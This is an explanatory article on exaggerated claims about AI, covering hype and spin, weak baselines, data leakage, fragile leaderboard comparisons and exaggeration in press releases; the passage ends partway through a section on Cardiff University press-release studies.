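# Inflated claims about AI in research, journalism and business, and their effect on how risk is perceived

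## What makes a claim about AI inflated

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that normally requires human thought, such as translating text or recognising faces. Few people can test these systems themselves, so they learn what the systems can do, and how much to worry about them, from research papers, company announcements, news stories and speeches. The people who write these often benefit from making strong claims. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that plentiful funding and impatient investors reward researchers for exaggerating how fast and inventive their work is and for playing down doubts about its safety.

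Inflated claims about AI are as old as the field. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) write in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to draw attention and money to a summer workshop. In 1973 James Lighthill reported in Britain that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers promised. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, cites that finding in explaining the funding cuts that led to the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in money and interest.

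A claim is inflated if it is stronger than the evidence the person making it had at the time. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, which may take decades to answer.

### Evidence and truth

Thais uses a similar test for what the paper calls "AI hype", which is any claim about performance, story about capability or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For Thais, empirical support requires a well-designed and reproducible study, a result that holds outside the original experiment, and wording that describes the result precisely. A real result can therefore become an inflated claim through wording alone, for example when a writer reports that a model "understands language" because it scored well on a multiple-choice test.

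American consumer law also considers whether a company had evidence for a claim, as well as whether the claim was true. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused Workado of advertising a tool as "98 percent" accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. In independent testing on general-purpose text, the tool was 53 percent accurate. The Federal Register (2025) summarises the complaint as alleging that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado could not substantiate it when making it. The FTC's final order requires the company to hold reliable evidence for any such claim "at the time it is made", even if the claim turns out to be true.

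A forecast made without good grounds can still come true by luck. In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed at Cornell University. The New York Times reported, in a passage that LaCroix and colleagues quote, that the Navy expected the computer growing out of it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The perceptron had 400 light sensors and imitated a single neuron, as Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* (2026) explains. Its ability to sort simple images was no reason to expect speech. Neural networks, the family of programs that descends from it, now see, talk and write, but they have not been shown to be conscious. The forecast therefore came true only in part, some sixty years later.

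Evidence can also mislead a careful speaker. BERT, a 2018 language model (a program trained on large amounts of text), did well on a standard test of whether a system can follow an argument. Niven and Kao then showed, in work that Thais cites, that accidental statistical cues in the test's wording accounted for the score. Anyone who had already credited BERT with the skill was wrong, even though an accepted test had supported the claim. The most straightforward claims stay close to what was measured. For example, Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, reports that BERT scores slightly below chance on one set of common-sense puzzles, while the later model DeBERTa reaches 96 percent.

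| | True, or later came true | False |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supported the claim when its maker made it | DeBERTa beats BERT on a set of common-sense puzzles | BERT can follow an argument (the test had a hidden flaw) |
| Evidence did not support it: an inflated claim | Successors of the perceptron will see, talk and write | Workado's detector is 98 percent accurate |

The BERT example's place in the table is less certain than the others'. Thais would probably consider "can follow an argument" too strong a claim to base on any multiple-choice score, which would move it to the lower row. The placement depends largely on how far the wording goes beyond what the test measured.

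How much evidence a claim needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2020) gives the case of Patricia Hunt, a biologist who found in 1998 that a chemical leaching from plastic cages damaged the eggs of mice. Hunt warned the public about the same chemical in baby bottles, with little evidence about humans, and industry representatives accused her of alarmism. Intemann argues that it may be reasonable to require less evidence when infants are at risk. This makes "inflated" partly a value judgement, so inflated claims are harder to count. The problem is smaller when speakers state their confidence, because "this may harm infants, and we should stop using it until we know" needs far less evidence than "this harms infants".

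### Hype, spin, lies and mistakes

"Hype" is the usual word for inflated claims about AI, and writers use it in several senses. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines it as the "misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI capabilities and performance". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a social process in which promises about the future raise expectations and attract investment, and disappointment often follows. Intemann uses "hype" only for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated danger "alarmism", whereas *The hype effect*, an experiment on AI news, applies the word to both good and bad outcomes. It is useful to distinguish hype, which many speakers create together, from an inflated claim, which is a single statement that a reader can check against the speaker's evidence.

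Lying depends on what the speaker believes. Thais recounts that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems), to get better figures for its marketing. But an enthusiast who believes every word can inflate a claim just as badly. A false claim that matched its maker's evidence is an honest error instead, as with BERT and the flawed test.

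Some related terms apply to particular settings. Spin is reporting in a scientific paper that makes the results look better than they are without stating anything false. AI washing is a business's use of false or unsupported claims about whether it uses AI or what its AI can do, as in the Workado advertisement. A later section covers the legal tests. Puffery is praise so vague, such as "the smartest assistant ever", that the law assumes no reasonable person relies on it. A claim of "98 percent accurate" is not puffery, because a buyer can check it.

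Forecasts need to be judged separately, by whether the evidence at the time justified their certainty. In the early 1960s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, a line that appears in a book extract from Macmillan. The prediction was inflated because Simon wrote "will" when no machine of the time gave grounds for such certainty. Its failure alone does not show inflation, since a forecaster who gives an event a one-in-three chance should expect it not to happen most of the time. Some claims about the future are not phrased as forecasts. In 2017 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said of self-driving cars that "we can realize this vision right now", a statement listeners could check against the cars of that year.

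A writer can also mislead through framing, the choice of which facts, words and comparisons to emphasize, even when every sentence is true. Intemann describes a 1995 news story, based on an American Heart Association press release, which said that a common type of blood-pressure drug might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60 percent. The story reported the studies correctly but left out that they covered only short-acting versions at higher than normal doses, and that the danger was mainly to people who already had heart disease. Some patients stopped taking their medicine.

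### Words with two meanings

A single word often frames a claim about AI. Most words have several related senses, which linguists call polysemy, and this is usually harmless. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when a speaker benefits from two senses at once, a narrow technical one for colleagues and a rich everyday one for everybody else. They add that the speaker need not intend to deceive. It is enough that the misreading is foreseeable and that funders, editors and customers reward the ambiguous word. They call the resulting practice "glosslighting", which means using a redefined word for the familiar meaning it evokes while keeping the technical definition to fall back on.

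The word "reasoning" can inflate a claim about AI. Wei and colleagues found that a language model answers some problems better if the user has it write out intermediate steps first, a method they named "chain of thought". They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but titled the paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". A specialist may take the word to mean that the program writes steps and scores higher, while a lay reader takes it to mean that the program thinks a problem through as a person would. "Alignment" can mislead the public about safety in the same way. It suggests harmony between a machine and human values, but engineers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a system's answers fit a set of recorded human preferences.

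Older, more ordinary words can mislead in the same way. Wilson points out that researchers have long said that a program "predicts" a category for a text. People reasonably suppose that a human must understand something to predict it, but researchers do not agree that a language model must. Wilson advises telling the audience what such a word means in context and describing the test behind it.

LaCroix and colleagues describe an "agentic" AI system as a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats. The description is fair, but it does not settle what such a loop can accomplish, so they go too far in concluding that the novelty lies mostly in the label. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system observably does from the capacities beneath that behavior. Given this distinction, the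 word "reasoning" inflates a claim when it leads readers to expect abilities that no test has shown, but not merely because the machinery is simple.

### Underclaiming

Critics of AI can make the opposite error, underclaiming, which means stating a system's abilities or risks more weakly than the evidence supports. The term comes from Bowman, who works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and who meant it to describe scholarly writing.

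Bowman's main example concerns a reading test. In 2017 Jia and Liang altered its passages in ways that fooled programs but not people, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 out of 100 on the harder version. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on that version. The 2017 finding was sound, but it was misleading to cite it three years later as a fact about "current" systems, as later papers did. This delay is common. Of ten papers analysing language models that Bowman drew at random from a 2021 conference, none examined a model newer than summer 2019.

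A philosophical argument can turn into an underclaim in much the same way. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts this under that definition but notes that it can't be used to predict how well a system will translate or answer questions. Several papers cited it as if it could be used that way.

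*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on AI in democratic debate, calls underclaiming a reasonable caution against the enthusiasts. But caution that fits the evidence is not underclaiming in Bowman's sense, and underclaiming does not cancel out overclaiming when different people read each. The section on company forecasts and warnings discusses how much harm underclaiming does.

### Too capable, too safe, too dangerous

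Risk perception is how likely, severe and urgent people judge a danger to be. An inflated claim can raise or lower it, depending on what the speaker exaggerates.

Claims that exaggerate what a system can do have mixed effects on perceived risk. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla, called self-driving "almost" a solved problem. A car owner who believed this would think a crash less likely and might watch the road less, while a taxi driver who believed it would think the loss of a livelihood more urgent. Claims that exaggerate safety have a simpler effect, since they should lower every part of the judgement of risk. They also overlap with underclaiming, because a company that calls a system safe despite holding test results that show a danger has both exaggerated its safety and underclaimed its risk. If the company had not tested the system, it would only have exaggerated its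 safety.

Exaggerated danger would normally raise alarm. Bowman cites a 2017 headline, "Facebook Shuts Down AI Robot After It Creates Its Own Language", as an example of media hype. But alarm does not always lead to action. The University of Oxford's project page for *Hype in AI* suggests that people may overreact or ignore the problem altogether. Duarte (2024), in *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, reports that some researchers see talk of human extinction and commercial hype as two aspects of the same phenomenon. That may be right about particular speakers, but a frightening tone does not show whether a claim is inflated, and a grim warning supported by good evidence is not.

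Duarte's own article shows that a small change in wording can inflate a claim. The title describes the AI bubble as deflating, but the first sentence says only that it "might be starting to burst".

### One result, five wordings

In this invented example, a university team tests a language model on questions about drug interactions and publishes the result in a paper. A minister later repeats the result in a speech.

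| Stage | Wording | What the writer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | On 500 multiple-choice questions the model answered 87% correctly. Forty pharmacists, without reference books and with 45 seconds for each question, averaged 84%. When we reworded the questions as patients might ask them, the model's score fell to 61%. | Nothing |
| Abstract | The model outperforms pharmacists on a benchmark of reasoning about drug interactions. | Left out the time limit, the missing books and the 61%; called answering "reasoning" |
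| Press release | New AI understands drug interactions better than pharmacists and could prevent dangerous prescriptions. | Made a test score into an understanding; added a use that nobody had tried |
| Headline | AI beats pharmacists at catching deadly drug mixes | Moved from exam questions to real prescriptions; cut "could" |
| Speech | We already have AI that is safer than your pharmacist, and our rules are keeping it from patients. | Made skill into safety, and an experiment into a product |

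The abstract is spin, and its result is less certain than it looks. For a score of 87% on 500 questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 500, or about 1.5 percentage points. That gives a 95% margin of roughly three points either way, which is as large as the lead over the pharmacists. The word "reasoning" is an example of strategic polysemy. The press officer naturally renders it as "understands", but if anyone objects, the team can reply that it meant only performance on the benchmark.

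Nobody in the chain has to have lied, and each writer is responsible for the evidence they had, which differed. The press officer had the whole paper. The journalist may have had only the press release, but that still included the word "could". The minister had a headline, which would have supported little more than the sentence "a newspaper reports that AI did well against pharmacists".

A rival politician could use the same headline to claim that machines have overtaken pharmacists and will soon decide, unsupervised, which medicines patients take. That speech would exaggerate the danger, based on the same 500 questions that the minister used to exaggerate safety. A sceptic who quoted only the 61% and concluded that language models cannot answer questions about medicines would be underclaiming.

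## Overstatement in AI research papers

An overstatement is a claim stronger than the study's design or data allow. In the invented example of the drug questions, the research paper was accurate and the overstatement began in its abstract. In real papers it often begins earlier, when a team compares its system with a poor rival, reports only the results that went well, lets the test questions leak into the training data, or describes a sound result too strongly.

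People who count overstatements compare each claim with the study behind it. They rarely know whether an overstatement was deliberate, so their counts mix deliberate exaggeration with honest errors.

### Weak baselines

A typical paper in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, reports that a new method beats an existing one, called the baseline. This result means little if the baseline is poor.

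The most detailed evidence on overstatement comes from physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research on partial differential equations, which engineers use to describe how fluids such as air and water move. Specialists have spent decades improving solvers, the standard programs that find approximate answers to these equations. A neural network can learn to produce similar answers, and McGreivy and Hakim think its only possible advantage is speed.

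Speed comparisons can mislead because a standard solver runs faster, but less accurately, on a coarser grid. Many teams compared the running time of a less accurate neural network with that of a standard solver at the very accurate setting they needed to produce training data. McGreivy and Hakim point out that the same method could make a solver on a coarse grid appear many times faster than the same solver on a fine one. They therefore require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time. They also require an efficient solver for the equation in question, since a poor choice can be hundreds of times slower than a good one.

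"Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related ..." looked for every paper up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. It found 82, of which 76 reported that machine learning was faster, four that it was slower, and two similar or mixed results. Of the 76, 60 (79 percent) used a weak baseline, 14 made a fair comparison, and two were doubtful. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

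McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard solver did better in seven. The table shows four of the ten.

| Problem | Original claim for machine learning | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of an incompressible fluid in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| The same problem, another team | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
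| A substance carried along by a flow, in one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation in two dimensions, often used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

Many teams chose the wrong solver partly because few machine-learning researchers are experts in numerical methods, and the experts publish few head-to-head comparisons that outsiders could consult. Even specialists can struggle to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation. McGreivy and Hakim also blame a bias towards positive results. Researchers make many small choices during a project, often after seeing some results, and conferences reward those who report success. McGreivy and Hakim stress that most of these researchers mean well and want to find uses for machine learning.

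McGreivy and Hakim judged fairness themselves, but they passed any paper they were unsure about, so their count is probably not too harsh. They left out weather and climate and found no qualifying paper from before 2016. The 79 percent figure therefore describes the early years of one subfield and is little evidence of how useful machine learning is to science today.

The same problem has appeared in research on language models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested, under identical conditions, several methods that were supposed to make models better at mathematics. Many of the reported gains did not hold up against baselines whose settings had been adjusted with equal care.

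Sometimes there is no obviously correct baseline. To measure how much a model gains from chain of thought, a team needs its score without the intermediate steps, but many models write those steps even when the user asks for the answer alone. An evaluator can accept this or begin the reply for the model so that it has to answer immediately. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared these baselines across 29 openly available models, six larger ones and a commercial flagship. In about one pair of models in five, the choice of baseline reversed which model gained more. Neither baseline is weak, but a claim about the gain is incomplete unless it specifies which one was used. The paper recommends measuring with the same request that the eventual users will make.

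### Selective reporting

Even fair comparisons can mislead if only the favorable ones are published. To look for missing unfavorable results, McGreivy and Hakim examined physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of solver that specialists know to be far slower than standard programs at ordinary problems. They compared a random sample of 60 papers that applied this method to fluid equations with the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver. Of the 76 abstracts, 61 (80 percent) compared the new method's speed or computing requirements with a standard solver's, while only five of the 60 abstracts in the random sample (8 percent) did.

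The two groups of papers are not fully comparable. McGreivy and Hakim chose the 76 papers because they compared speeds, whereas the 60 were not chosen for that reason. Some users of the slower method may also value it for other work, such as inferring unknown quantities from measurements. It is still striking that 53 of the 60 teams never mentioned in their papers how their method's efficiency compared with a standard solver's.

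The field's abstracts also report mostly good results. In a random sample of 232 that mentioned a good or bad experimental result, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. Three of the 76 winning teams compared their method with a strong baseline in the body of the paper but with a weaker one in the abstract, which is the part most people read.

Medical researchers have studied overstatement for longer, under the name "spin". *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) examined 62 studies from January to early September 2019 that used machine learning to predict an outcome in cancer, such as how long patients would survive. It excluded studies that relied on medical images or genetic data.

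None of the 62 teams had made a study plan available, so Dhiman and colleagues compared each paper's methods section with its results. The two did not match in 15 studies, or 24 percent (the review's abstract gives 27 percent). In 13 of these, the team had added analyses that its methods section didn't mention. Of the other two teams, one had planned five algorithms and reported two, and the other had planned four models and reported only the "most robust". An unplanned analysis may be sensible, but a team that tries many analyses will find some that look good by luck, and a reader who sees only those can't tell that luck produced them.

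Weak baselines appeared here as well. Of the 36 teams that built more than one model, 32 compared their models in the discussion section, although none had made the comparison an aim of the study or calculated how many patients it would need. Twelve concluded that machine learning had outperformed regression, the standard statistical method. These comparisons were often unfair because the researchers let the machine-learning model fit curves and combinations of factors but restricted regression to straight lines. Thirty-two of the 62 teams also compared their model with one published by others, and 19 of these said theirs was better. Only one team had run the published model on its own patients, while the rest compared scores from different groups of people.

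To compare their own models, 25 of the 32 teams used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a model that overstates every patient's risk by ten percentage points scores the same as one that gets the risks right. Eleven teams recommended their models for use in clinics as the next step. Only three of them had checked whether the predicted risks matched what happened to patients, and none had tested whether using the model would lead to better decisions.

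### Data leakage

Data leakage lets a model score well without having learned what the test is supposed to measure. It happens, for example, when scans of the same patient end up in both the training and test data, or when the data include a clue that would not exist in practice, such as a record of treatment for the disease the model should predict. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 20 reviews of errors in 17 fields of science that use machine learning. The errors affected 329 papers, and all 20 reviews reported leakage.

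A later version of Kapoor and Narayanan's survey listed 294 papers with data leakage. By mid-2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, according to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan call these known cases a lower bound. The share of all papers with the problem is unknown because nobody has checked the rest with the same care.

Data leakage can give the most flawed studies the highest reported accuracy. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) graded published models by the severity of their leakage and found that reported accuracy rose with it. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about microscope slides of human tissue. On two widely used tests, the highest published accuracies came from systems with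 more than 90 percent overlap between training and test cases. Several later teams used one of the contaminated tests as if it were independent, without mentioning the overlap. The audit could not completely separate the effect of leakage from differences in test difficulty.

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of a data leak on a model's score. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) describes one in which researchers train the same type of model twice on the same data, once with a deliberate leak and once without, and subtract one score from the other. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured leaks across 2,047 datasets. Trying several versions of a model and keeping whichever does best on the final test, a common mistake, raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.045. That is modest for any single paper but can easily change which model ranks first.

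A whole field can overstate its progress by using one public test for years. Researchers built a new test for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and every image-recognition model they tried scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the old one. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* cites this drop as evidence that long reuse had inflated the old scores. But the new photographs may have been slightly harder, which would also have lowered the scores.

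Whether leakage produces an inflated claim depends on what the team could have known. Researchers who unknowingly download a contaminated test are in the same position as those who credited BERT with following an argument, but researchers who choose their model by its test score know they have done so.

### "State of the art"

A paper can report sound numbers but describe them too strongly. Dhiman and colleagues searched the cancer studies for words such as "novel", "accurate" and "superior", and judged in context whether the methods and results justified each one. They found at least one unjustified use in 35 of the 62 studies (56 percent). One team wrote that its neural network "outperforms logistic regression", based only on AUC.

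AI researchers have a stock phrase for the best result so far, "state of the art", often shortened to SOTA. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, measured the share of abstracts that used it among papers accepted by major conferences in 2025. The share ranged from 20 percent at ACL, a conference on language, to 41 percent at CVPR, a conference on computer vision.

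Such a claim often rests only on the mean score over a set of tasks. Oh argues that readers also expect the lead to be large enough to matter, the winner to win most of the tasks, and the ranking to stay the same if a few tasks are removed. Oh tests each expectation with a standard statistic.

Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of four others. A's mean lead is (10 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 5 = 1.2 points, so A would top the leaderboard. The standard deviation of the five leads, which measures how much they vary, is √[(8.8² + 4 × 2.2²) ÷ 4], or about 4.9 points.

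| Diagnostic | Formula | Fails at or below | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | mean of δ ÷ standard deviation of δ | 0.2 | 1.2 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 0.24, a narrow pass |
| Win rate | number of tasks with δ > 0, ÷ k | 0.6 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, a fail |
| Breakdown point | fewest tasks whose removal ends A's lead, ÷ k | 0.2 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, a fail |

Without the one task it wins, A trails B by a point on average. Oh calls a comparison "fragile" if it fails any of the three tests, so this one is fragile. A may still be the right choice for somebody who cares mainly about the task it wins. But anybody who read that A "outperforms" B and used A for one of the other four tasks would do slightly worse than with B.

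Oh applied the tests to ten public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025, comparing every pair of models in the top 20 on each (top 14 for the forecasting benchmark).

| Leaderboard | Task | Fragile pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 39% |
| Open VLM | Questions about images | 42% |
| LiveBench | Language and reasoning tasks that change regularly | 44% |
| Open ASR | Turning speech into text | 46% |
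| VBench | Making videos | 54% |
| TabArena, regression | Predicting numbers from tables of data | 58% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Sorting table entries into several classes | 59% |
| TabArena, binary | Sorting table entries into two classes | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | The same forecasts, with large misses counting for more | 75% |

Of the 1,702 pairs, 891 (52 percent) were fragile, which supports Oh's summary that more than half of the comparisons lack some property that readers expect. But Oh overstates the result by writing that the rate stays above 50 percent on all ten leaderboards even with the most lenient thresholds. Four of the ten are below 50 percent with the ordinary thresholds.

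These figures show how often a claim that one model beats another would be shaky if somebody made it. Oh did not check which claims researchers had made. They are likely to be about models at the top of the table, where the evidence is also weakest. On HELM MMLU, 53 percent of pairs among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20 percent among the top sixty, and the leader was ahead of the runner-up by less than a tenth of one percent. On TabArena's two-class tasks, the leader's margin was 0.0001 in AUC. Even the smallest gain from choosing a model by its test score in the leakage experiments was more than a hundred times larger.

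Adding more tasks to a benchmark would not necessarily help. When Oh reduced HELM MMLU from 57 subjects to seven, the share of fragile pairs fell from 39 to 30 percent. A low win rate can also mean that a benchmark tests very different skills and that each model is good at some of them. Oh leaves open whether a low win rate of this kind is a flaw in the evidence or a property of the benchmark.

Oh also answers the objection that people choosing a model need only the mean. Oh agrees that the mean helps them find a good model but denies that it justifies calling the model superior. The distinction is sound, and a paper that reports "the lowest average error on these five tasks" gives people choosing a model all they need.

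### Counting sensational words

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) measured wording on a much larger scale in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*. They counted words that sound promotional in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Between 2015 and 2024, the rate of these words rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100, or from about two to a little over three in a 200-word abstract. Words that stress novelty became 2.2 times as common, and words that stress scale became three times as common. The rate rose far more slowly among preprints in other fields.

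Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analysed 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024, using a list of 139 "hype terms" from earlier research on medical grant applications. The terms became more common in all 23 fields they studied. Business papers used the most for much of that time, but computer science papers now use more.

These counts may measure a change of style rather than exaggeration. Rangarajan and Krishnan describe the words as language that claims more "than what the evidence warrants", but counting words does not show whether the evidence supports a claim. Cunningham and colleagues' list includes "novel", "robust", "efficient" and "first". In computer science, an efficient algorithm needs little time or memory, and a robust one keeps working when its input changes. A field that studies these properties more will use the words more, even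 if every use is accurate. Dhiman and colleagues also searched for "novel", but they objected to it only after reading the study.

Results also improved, as the gains from BERT to DeBERTa on common-sense puzzles show. Datasets and models became far larger over the same years, and "large-scale" is often the plainest description of them. If achievements grew as fast as the use of such adjectives, the papers of 2024 were no more exaggerated than those of 2015. A word count cannot show whether they did, because it does not measure achievement.

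Oh's figures are another reason for caution. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of abstracts containing the phrase "state of the art" fell from 53 to 41 percent at CVPR and from 33 to 20 percent at ACL, but rose from 25 to 28 percent at NeurIPS. Direct claims to be the best thus became less common at some conferences while promotional words in general were spreading. Fashions in vocabulary differ between conferences, and one list of words may miss promotional language that another includes.

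Writing software explains part of the recent rise. In both studies, the rise sped up after late 2022, when chatbots that could draft an abstract became widely available. Cunningham and colleagues scored papers by how many words typical of AI-written text they contained. In the four fields they examined closely, the papers with the highest scores had about 30 percent more hype terms than those with the lowest. Some of this difference may be circular, since their list of AI-typical words includes the hype term "groundbreaking". Still, when a chatbot adds "groundbreaking" to the description of a modest result, the authors publish a stronger claim on the same evidence, even if none of them chose the word.

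The counts are good evidence that abstracts have become more promotional, but weak evidence that the claims overstate the results more than they used to. Testing that requires comparing each claim with the results.

### Scoring claims with RIGOURATE

Checking claims by hand is slow, so James, Xiao and colleagues built a program to do it (*RIGOURATE*, 2026). The program takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction and finds the relevant passages, figures and tables in the body. It then scores the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated) and gives a short explanation.

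To train the program, James and colleagues collected 872 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, along with the reviewers' comments. Eight language models picked out 10,641 claims by majority vote and selected the evidence for each. They scored the claims first from the paper alone, then with each reviewer's comments added. Adding the comments made the scores harsher by an average of 0.028. James and colleagues used the scores to train smaller models to make the same judgement.

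James and colleagues wrote several versions of a claim from a 2023 paper about embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text. Experiments had shown that training moves embeddings towards a central point, the origin, and the evidence stayed the same for every version. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and called the movement one of several processes at work scored 0.1 for overstatement. One that described a "consistent" movement and said it "clarifies" neglected regions scored 0.6. A version that claimed to "formally prove" the effect scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof.

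Two people with doctoral-level training also rated 30 of the claims. Their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The other checks mostly compare language models with one another. For example, the best of the smaller models had a correlation of 0.65 with the average score from the original eight. James and colleagues also kept only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall mark, so an average over their collection would not fairly represent the field.

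The program's main weakness is that it checks claims only against evidence in the paper itself. If a table shows that a neural network ran a thousand times faster than a standard solver, the claim "a thousand times faster" fits the evidence, however poor the solver was. The program would miss leaked test data for the same reason. James and colleagues say that a high score should prompt a person to look more closely at a paper and should not be grounds for rejecting it.

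### Proposed rules for conferences

Conferences decide which AI papers get attention, so several of these researchers want them to change their rules. Rangarajan and Krishnan propose seven standards for a trial at NeurIPS in 2027:

- no more than two new acronyms in an abstract
- a minimum level of readability
- three named core references, with every other reference tied to a specific claim
- a figure that explains the main contribution without help from the text
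- a 100-word summary in plain language
- a glossary of acronyms
- a free program that checks papers against the standards

None of the seven standards limits sensational words, although the checking program would count them. A paper could therefore meet every standard and still claim too much. "AI beats pharmacists", for example, is short, contains one familiar acronym and is very easy to read. The plain-language summary might spread an inflated claim further, because press officers and journalists would probably copy from it. Nobody has yet tested Rangarajan and Krishnan's proposals, although they point out that medical journals with enforced style rules have kept their abstracts more readable than journals without such rules.

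Cunningham and colleagues want publishers to require authors to declare any use of AI in writing a paper. These declarations would help researchers study how chatbots affect wording, but they would not make a paper's claims more accurate.

Oh's proposals address claims directly and require no new experiments. Authors would write "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state of the art" and report the win rate and effect size. Reviewers would check whether the wording fits the statistics and stop routinely demanding a comparison with the latest leader. Leaderboards would show how uncertain their rankings are. Oh admits that "ranks first" could soon suggest as much as "state of the art" did, so the statistics should appear beside it.

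Oh also argues that conferences must impose such rules, because a team that tones down its claims on its own will lose out to bolder rivals. The cancer studies support this, since only three of the 62 teams said they had used TRIPOD, a checklist medical researchers already had for reporting prediction models. Dhiman and colleagues recommend TRIPOD again, and add that teams should publish their plans in advance, allow regression models the same flexibility as the models they are compared with, and report whether predicted risks match real outcomes.

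McGreivy and Hakim want researchers to compare a new solver with both standard programs and other machine-learning methods, and to explain in a separate passage why the baseline is a strong one. Reviewers could reject a paper for an unfair comparison, but not because the new method did worse in a fair one. Conferences could also accept registered reports, in which reviewers judge a study's plan and promise publication before anyone knows the result. Researchers would then have much less reason to hide a poor result. Funders could pay scientists to set difficult problems with a clear way of checking the answers, as biologists did with the CASP contest for predicting the shapes of proteins.

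These changes would reduce overstatement more than rules about adjectives would. In one case, a stronger baseline cut a claimed speed-up from a thousandfold to sevenfold. But McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that most of their reforms would not benefit machine-learning researchers, who would have to do more work for each paper and publish more negative results.

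## Exaggeration in academic press releases and a tested remedy

Better conference rules would make papers more accurate, but most people learn of scientific results from the news. Many news stories start from a press release, a short account of a result that a university, journal or company sends to journalists. Between 2014 and 2020, Petroc Sumner and other researchers at Cardiff University published studies, all on health research, of how claims change between the paper, the press release and the news story, and whether press offices could keep them accurate.

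### Comparing releases with papers

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected all 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 about published studies. For each release, they found the original paper and any national press coverage, 668 news stories in total. Coding each release with its paper and stories took three to four hours.

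The coders looked for advice to change behavior, causal claims drawn from correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from studies of animals, cells or simulations. Correlations are poor evidence of cause. If people who drink wine have more of some disease, the wine may cause it, but the disease may also lead people to drink, or something else may cause both. The coders therefore graded causal wording on a seven-point scale, with "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" low on the scale, "might increase cancer risk" higher, and "increases cancer risk" at the top. They counted a release as exaggerated if its headline or first two sentences made a stronger claim than the paper's abstract or discussion.

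Sumner and colleagues counted a release as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper it described. They did not judge whether the data supported either one, so a release that accurately repeats an overstated paper does not count as exaggerated. Dhiman and colleagues' cancer studies suggest that such papers are common. A release can also be right to go further than its paper if the paper was too cautious. Sumner and colleagues think this is rare, because the pressure to publish already pushes scientists towards the strongest claim they can defend.

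They found exaggerated advice in the release in 85 of the 213 cases (40 percent) where the paper, the release or the news gave any advice. They found exaggerated causal claims in 60 of 182 releases about correlational studies (33 percent), and exaggerated inference to humans in 38 of 105 releases about studies that did not involve people (36 percent). People often misquote these percentages as shares of all 462 releases.

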